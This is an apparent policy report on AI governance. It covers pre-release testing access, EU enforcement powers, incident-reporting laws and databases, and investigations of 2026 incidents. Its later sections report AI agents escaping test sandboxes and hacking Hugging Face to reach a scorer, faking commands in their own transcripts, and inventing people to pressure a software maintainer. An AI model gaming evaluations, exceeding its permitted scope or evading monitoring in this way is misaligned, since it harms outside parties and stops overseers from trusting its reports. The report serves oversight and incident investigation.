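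The block ended after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026), and Narayan announced the next day that the institute would keep its early access. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He was still very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

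Although the request only postponed British tests, they lost much of their purpose once the models had launched. The institute could still try Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models as a customer, but it could no longer warn anyone before the launch or get the developer to repair a fault first. The loss of Mythos 5.1 was more serious, because Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Just under six weeks passed between its launch and Narayan's announcement, which is a long time if capabilities really are doubling every four months.

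All the reports of the reversal concern only Britain. A country that relies on the institute's findings instead of doing its own testing will therefore also depend on the White House's permission, but it will have no minister present when that permission is discussed.

### The EU's powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains the procedure. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other information showing whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model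 itself. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Office can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

These powers let the Commission supervise models that are already on the market, but give it no general right to see a model before launch, which the British institute had, lost and regained. The two arrangements would complement each other well if the same body had both.

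The Commission sent its first formal requests at the end of August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

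In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission privately before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 9 October Virkkunen convened the Commission's panel of scientific experts, which includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The AI Office followed the panel's advice and asked both companies for information.

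The Commission's spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some reports called this an investigation. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

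The Act's exemption for research may give the companies a defence. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market and not models still in testing, and the hacks happened during tests. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but begin to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports both positions. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

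The official's theory is the narrower of the two. It would make a company responsible for damage in Europe wherever the test took place, but would not cover a test that stayed inside its sandbox. Under the argument from risk assessment, a company could be at fault before anything escaped, but this is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research. The lawyers' reading also has a limit, because a company may experiment on a model that it already sells. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers start only when a product goes on sale, and the ordinary law on hacking covers an agent that breaks out of a laboratory before then.

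### Should these states try to constrain developers?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies build their models. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is an effective tool. But he expects that if any rule seriously burdens a company, the company will enlist the US administration's help to avoid it. He thinks that foreign regulation of technology worked best when nobody important was paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law, and that politicians everywhere now watch AI closely.

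Leicht also objects that a government has limited influence in Washington, and if it uses that influence to restrain developers for the good of the world, it has less to use for its own citizens. He believes that campaigns for foreign rules have made Americans more suspicious of AI safety in general. He would have these countries work on deployment, meaning how people and organisations use AI once it exists. In his view, they should build defences against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, protect workers whose income may move to American companies, and keep the uneven spread of AI from setting off conflicts.

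Schwab and colleagues reply that the countries in their study have largely made this change already. Most of the provisions they found concern government purchasing, public services, online platforms, banks and other users of AI. Even among the evaluation duties, 43 fall on organisations that deploy a system and 40 on providers. Schwab and colleagues regard this as deliberate, not as a failed attempt to govern models.

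This reply shows that Leicht's criticism covers less than he supposes, but not that laws aimed at developers work. It also leaves a weakness in the laws on deployment unaddressed. A financial regulator's fraud rule applies only when there is fraud. If a model fails badly without causing a suspicious transaction, a data breach or a service outage, perhaps nobody has a duty to act. Incident reporting has the same gap, and half the jurisdictions in the study have no reporting duty of their own.

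Events since the summer support both sides. Leicht wrote before the AI Office's powers took effect, and the Commission has used them on American companies sooner than his essay might suggest. But so far it has only asked questions and has fined no one, which falls well short of the burdensome enforcement he calls unrealistic. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a better test of his claim, especially since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

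The British episode fits Leicht's view of American power, but it also raises a problem for his remedy, which depends on access to models. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), by Leicht and Ball, argues that such countries can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Three months later, Leicht predicted on his blog, in *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective", and the June export controls soon proved him right. Defence also depends on this access. Narayan said in October that two pilot projects had used frontier models to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in British government systems, work that another export ban could interrupt. Countries could escape this dependence by building a frontier model together, but in a June interview with Tom Reed, Leicht judged that they probably won't.

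A country can accept Leicht's advice and still need testers. A health ministry choosing a chatbot has to know how it behaves, whether or not the ministry hopes to change how the developer trains it. Testing the finished product is often enough for a buying decision, and the ministry can make access a condition of the contract. But to learn whether an unreleased model can help someone attack a power grid, a country needs early access, which only the developer or the developer's government can grant.

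Commenting on Leicht's argument, Oladimeji objects that it suits places like Canada, the EU and the UK, which have functioning institutions and real technical capacity. Nigeria has 220 million people and a strong financial technology industry, but almost no say in the decisions others make about AI. Its only entry in the mapping is a bill, still in committee, under which a regulator would accredit AI auditors. Nigeria will have to train or hire auditors before the regulator can accredit any.

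## How governments learn of AI incidents

A government that cannot test models before release can only learn about their failures afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the European Commission about their models' break-ins before disclosing them publicly in July 2026, but most other governments presumably found out from the news.

Officials can learn of an AI incident in three main ways. A law can require the company to report it, a public database can record it from press reports, or companies can report it to an exchange they run themselves and let governments observe. The July break-ins illustrate how much these routes differ.

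### The parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues argue that, in practice, nobody can enforce a duty to report serious incidents unless it specifies a recipient, a trigger (the event that makes a report compulsory), a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. Having a fixed deadline matters more than its length, because a company that must report "promptly" is never clearly late.

Only three of the six rules below have all four parts.

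| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Serious incident with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | Fine |
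| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, large developers only |
| India, cybersecurity guidelines | CERT-In, the national cyber response team | Cyber incident, including AI-assisted exploitation | Six hours | None stated |
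| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial supervisor | An AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk has occurred or may occur | "Immediately" | None |

The EU has the widest triggers for incident reporting. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act covers companies that sell into the EU wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

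Article 73 has all four parts and covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers the models that worry safety institutes most, but it sets no fixed deadline. The EU's code of practice adds a staged schedule, but only for the companies that signed it. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for Article 73 reports (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the draft does not cover the separate duty in Article 55.

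Reports under the two articles may also go to different offices. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that no EU body has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public. They also think the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that would count as serious in the common-sense meaning of the term.

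### What California and New York ask for

Two American states have the laws that apply most directly to the companies building frontier models. SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The statutes themselves, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these events:

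- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

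A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

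Summaries of these laws often make them sound broader than they are. Mengesha and colleagues write that they capture catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Under the statutes, however, a breach or loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it unless the thief used them to injure someone. The confusion may come from an earlier version of California's SB 53. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, broader definition, which includes a theft of weights that leads only to property damage.

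Under the stricter definition, Grok's mass production of sexualised images would not have been reportable in either state, because on a plain reading it caused no death or bodily injury. The July break-ins would probably not have met the first three triggers either. The fourth might apply, since it requires no harm, but lawyers could dispute whether an agent that escapes a hacking test has deceived its developer. The EU's trigger would fit the Grok case better, because it covers breaches of fundamental rights.

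Both American laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. A start-up that trains a frontier model before it has many customers must therefore report specified incidents to a designated recipient by a deadline, but faces no penalty under these laws if it fails to do so.

New York improves on California mainly by changing when the reporting period starts. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives it 72 hours from either deciding that an incident has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A prosecutor need only prove one of these, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its decision. New York will also charge large developers for the cost of running the office.

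The reports officials receive may be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports, but officials are required to review only those from companies. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority.

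Foreign governments can count on seeing only the yearly summaries of incident reports in California and New York. The summaries leave out names and anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. California's officials may pass a full report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law names no foreign recipient. New York's law lists "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

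### Borrowed channels in Asia

India and South Korea send reports on AI incidents through systems they already had for other purposes. This saves money, and officials already know the companies. But these systems may not cover all AI incidents.

Schwab and colleagues found Indian guidelines that add AI-assisted exploitation to the events companies must report to CERT-In within six hours, the shortest deadline in their study. This requirement would cover something like the July hacks if the victim were in India and knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, because nobody has attacked a computer. A separate Indian rule of 2026 requires online platforms to report material involving certain crimes but sets no deadline. Platforms that do not act can lose their legal protection for users' posts.

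South Korea's AI law created no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only one is in voluntary guidelines from the financial supervisor, which ask banks and other financial companies to report incidents immediately. An unusual strength of the guidelines is that a company should report when it fears an incident may occur, without waiting for harm. A draft notice under the AI law was out for consultation this summer and may fill part of the gap.

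A government can adapt an existing reporting channel with little effort, as Israel has done. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells banks to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes. Banks file these reports in the usual way, and officials can still identify the ones that involve AI.

China is outside the study but has duties of both kinds. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but they set no fixed deadline for the report. Illegal content in China includes political speech that the state forbids, so the reports serve censorship as well as safety. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a larger incident and operators of critical infrastructure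 one hour. These rules cover an AI failure only if it is also a cybersecurity incident.

### Jurisdictions with no duty

Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions and found 27 operative provisions that impose or recommend some form of incident reporting, and 78 confirmed absences. Many jurisdictions must have several absences each, so the total of 78 depends on how finely the researchers divided their searches.

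Ten of the twenty jurisdictions in the study have no incident reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany rely on EU law. Some governments have many provisions on AI but few or none on incidents. The Emirates have 32 provisions in the study's other areas, and Australia and the UK each have more than 40 provisions, only two of which concern incidents.

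Most of the 27 reporting provisions are weak. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a deadline in hours or days. Three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are from the EU, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with the generative AI they use. The courts report to another state body, which creates a record but does not make anyone outside the government accountable. Outside the EU, nothing in the sample that is now in force legally requires an AI provider to report a serious incident.

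Even a country with good reporting laws would learn about AI incidents one company at a time. If the same trick got bomb-making instructions out of four companies' models in the same month, each company would report on its own model, if it reported at all. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining such reports, so no official would have the job of noticing that all four described the same problem. Some financial regulators already require something similar by making firms group their incidents to look for common causes, but no AI rule in the study does.

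### Public databases

Public databases of AI incidents work without a reporting law, and any government can read them for free. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both collect news reports and group them by event. The OECD mainly uses software to find articles that seem to describe harm or danger from AI. The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether to add it.

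An official therefore reads about an event only after somebody notices the harm, suspects that AI was involved and tells a journalist or publishes something. The July break-ins became public because the companies disclosed them. If the companies had kept quiet, a database would have had nothing to collect until a victim spoke up.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that these collections favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harms. They add that a rising count is hard to interpret, because it can rise when each use of AI becomes more dangerous, when more people use AI, or when reporters become more interested in it. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they do not know how many people have been exposed to a disease.

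One case study shows that a count of incident records may be a poor measure of the amount of harm. A search of the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among American users who sought support found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of conversations these records described rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve records were individual cases, but three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and these probably account for most of the increase. An official who counted only records would see a sixfold rise, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least five thousandfold, much of which may reflect a single company's decision to publish a figure.

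### Missing records from Africa

According to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026), African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, roughly 18% of the world's population. If the 4.2% average held in 2025, about 15 of that year's 362 records in the AI Incident Database came from Africa, or about one for every 100 million people.

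Over the same period, one of the two databases gives Africa a share of incidents more than three times the other's. The true amount of harm is the same for both, so the gap must come from how each finds and selects its cases. A low share therefore does not show that AI does little harm in Africa. Iradukunda notes that the AI Incident Database searches regional sources, including African newspapers and fact-checkers, which may be why its share is higher.

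Most of the recorded African cases are deepfakes, scams and fraud, which victims and fact-checkers can spot without special equipment. Harm inside a government office, or harm spread thinly over many people, is much harder to find. Iradukunda argues that such cases go unrecorded because monitoring in Africa is severely underdeveloped, not because the databases are carelessly compiled.

Part of the gap may still be real, since probably fewer people use AI heavily in Africa than in the United States. Measuring that part would require figures on use by country, which companies seldom publish. Without them, the 1.3% figure is best treated as almost no evidence that the rate of harm is either high or low.

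The missing records matter outside Africa as well. According to a July 2026 report, Boko Haram, the jihadist group based around Lake Chad, had made extensive use of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks and to design and repair weapons. The group had found ways past the models' safeguards. The same models are available almost everywhere, and Boko Haram has links to international networks that could pass these methods on. Iradukunda also cites research showing that models are less safe in languages with little training data, many of them spoken mainly in Africa. Someone in Paris or London who speaks one of these languages can exploit the same weakness.

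A few paid monitors who speak the right languages would help more than another website. They could work for a university, a fact-checking group or an existing regulator, and send their cases to both databases. This would cost far less than a testing laboratory. Other countries would have a selfish reason to contribute, because they would get early notice of faults in models their citizens use.

### Exchange between companies

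Companies know about many incidents that never reach a regulator or a journalist. Some already share this knowledge with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Members can exchange details of jailbreaks and other flaws, threats such as particular attackers, and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, 2026; Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). A developer may also brief a government informally. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes such briefings from incident reporting, meaning formal notification. An informal briefing can be quicker and franker than a formal report, but the developer chooses which governments get one.

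On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts much of the world's open-source software, announced the proposal in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had just hacked, helped write the draft.

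Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report some near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The July break-ins fit these triggers almost exactly. A company could not avoid reporting by saying that its agent believed it was in a simulation, since under the draft "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

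A SAFE member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, with a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible data exposure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. It would also have to keep evidence, including prompts and records of the agent's actions, tools and permissions. An investigator would need this evidence, which is far more than the short statement California asks for. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls against them, which is not the job of any public body in the mapping study.

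Governments would get little from SAFE directly. Agencies could join as "non-controlling observers", but neither Axios nor the Linux Foundation says whether observers would see the confidential reports. If observers could see them, joining would be one of the cheapest ways for a small country to learn about incidents. If not, its officials would wait up to 30 days for a public account, which a member could withhold for legal or security reasons.

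SAFE is also still a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a request for comments. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But Nvidia helped write the draft, and when it came out, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most relevant incidents to report, were not members of the alliance. SAFE could still learn of their incidents from victims or cloud providers, but neither would have the developers' own records.

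### Penalties for silence and protection for candour

SAFE offers members no formal legal protection for what they disclose. Its backers expect companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms are used to sharing information about threats. That may work for attacks by outsiders, where the reporting company is a victim. But a company that reports that its own agent hacked a third party is admitting fault, and its lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as possible.

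SAFE's backers took their model from aviation. Pilots in the United States can report mistakes to a system run by NASA. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot who has used the system says he trusted it because NASA has no power to punish and no commercial interest in the result, it protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. SAFE could copy the confidentiality and try to be neutral, but a private exchange cannot grant legal immunity.

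Among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, India has gone furthest in encouraging companies to report incidents candidly. Its AI guidelines propose a national incident database to which companies could report without threat of penalty, and a committee on AI in finance recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach". Many other countries also have no penalty, but India is the only one in the study that deliberately left it out. The database is not yet operating, so there is no evidence on whether companies would use it. India also keeps some penalties, such as those in its rule for online platforms.

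The case for penalizing companies that don't report incidents is strongest when others could discover what happened. If a chatbot contributes to a death, relatives or reporters may find out, and a company that hid the case then has to explain why. The size of the penalty also matters. Anthropic spends roughly $12 billion a year, so a $1 million fine is less than it spends in an hour. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly sales would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales, which is large enough to concern its board.

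Often only the developer knows about a near miss. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a filter stops it, nobody outside the company is harmed and the only record is in the company's logs. Even a very large fine is a weak deterrent when the regulator has almost no chance of discovering the offence. No jurisdiction in the mapping study has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's code of practice mentions them but lets the developer decide whether they are important enough to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of one design problem. For AI, it seems sensible to have both, with penalties for hiding serious harm and protection for companies that voluntarily report near misses.

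Such protection needs limits, or companies will use it as an amnesty. The pilot's immunity covered only inadvertent violations that were reported promptly. An AI version could exclude recklessness and any harm the company already had to report, and it should not stop victims from suing.

One country's promise not to punish companies for what they report does not bind another country. A company that reported a near miss to India's database could still face questions from the European Commission about the same event, and the Commission's planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will not encourage other developers to report early. States that want to share these reports would first have to agree not to use them to punish the companies that filed them. Each state could still investigate if it had evidence of its own.

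## What it takes to investigate one serious incident

An official who receives an incident report usually learns what happened but not why. To find the cause, investigators have to secure the records, reconstruct the events, identify the model and its permissions, test competing explanations, reproduce the behaviour if possible, and recommend a repair. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all had to do this after AI agents acted against outsiders during hacking tests. In each case, whoever had built or run the agents held most of the evidence.

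### What investigators look for

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from industries such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the final error to decisions made long before. They sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include the training data, the training methods, the standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
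- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They come last in the chain, closest to the harm.

Suppose an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and sends a customer's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and a weak filter on what the agent reads is a system factor. A company using the agent could block the page, but it would normally need the developer to improve the filter.

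To choose between such explanations, investigators should have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and details of the agent's tools, according to Ezell and colleagues. The logs should include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Public incident databases rarely contain any of this, because contributions are voluntary and the material is sensitive.

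### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software, and they used a flaw in that server to get online. They then found leaked passwords and keys for Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its production systems.

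Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The team did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned fixes.

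### Securing the records

OpenAI had several chances to start collecting evidence earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the server since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. The server failed on 4 July. The next day, staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and preserved its storage.

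OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which erased the old messages from the live system. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript (the record of one agent's reasoning, commands and results) from before that date. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps in between.

A different problem with the later records is that agents could have altered them. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the main message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out.

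An authority that can order a company to keep its records, as the European Commission ordered X to do, could reduce such doubts. In this case, though, it would not have known which company to order until OpenAI came forward.

### Reconstructing the events

The outside team planned to spend two days at OpenAI. It started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board, and soon asked for more. By the second visit it had about 285 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. But OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity.

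For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for use of the message board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the team had about 1,300 in all. To check their coverage, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to an exact action and another six to a likely author, and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

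The extra visits changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had faked some of the commands in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. If the investigation had ended after the two planned days, the report would have left this out.

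The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but it could reach hours where clock readings were sparse.

Nobody could have read all this in six days. Many single transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The team used about $400,000 of free credits, roughly two years' pay for a specialist on the top British rate. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

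Sol was a questionable choice of assistant, because it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. One copy overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

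Another company's model might have been less biased, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor process its secrets. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem, if it was good enough.

### Identifying the model and its permissions

At first it was unclear how many models were involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said only that it was "a combination of different models". Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95% of the agents to the unreleased model and 5% to Sol, but could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

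The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. No prompt told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents needed only the ordinary right to install software to set up the message board. In the published report, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model.

### Testing competing causes

The transcripts suggest that the agents broke in to learn about the program that would score them, as well as to steal solutions to the test, the motive The Decoder reported in July. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scoring program was the main aim for around 60, and finding solutions or records was the main aim for around 30. An AI model made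 these classifications and the researchers had no time to check them closely, so the ranking of the aims is more reliable than the numbers.

The agents were looking for information about the scorer because an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, meaning that nobody can break into the program through the specified flaw. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not running that check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of them attacked a company to try to get around the check.

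In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the impossible tasks and the leaky server are contextual factors, and the mistaken belief about the scorer is a cognitive error. The system factors are much less clear. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, yet very few held back, and none tried to alert a human. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other. The team could not pursue this because the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

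The British institute (AISI) could test its explanations better because it had run the same kind of task many times with different models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and the nineteen unsanctioned actions came from ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

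A faulty prompt was an obvious possible cause. In some runs, it led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. The model seems to matter too. The published counts imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These counts somewhat overstate the evidence for a difference between models, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

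AISI had the logs because it was running the agents. Its security team noticed odd traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI then scanned all the transcripts by machine and had experts read the important ones, but it could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It did not train the models, and is working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the rest of the investigation.

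### Rerunning the behaviour

Anthropic could go further because it had both the records and the models. Its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explained the three break-ins by the models' having believed they were inside a simulation. The prompts had described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

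In September Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation after a series of experiments. Most were on Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Researchers first showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies rated 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only three times.

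The researchers then cut the transcript off at chosen points, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue. When they strengthened the signs of a real target just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the stronger signs. When a line stated explicitly that the machine was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

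In replays, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish its task.

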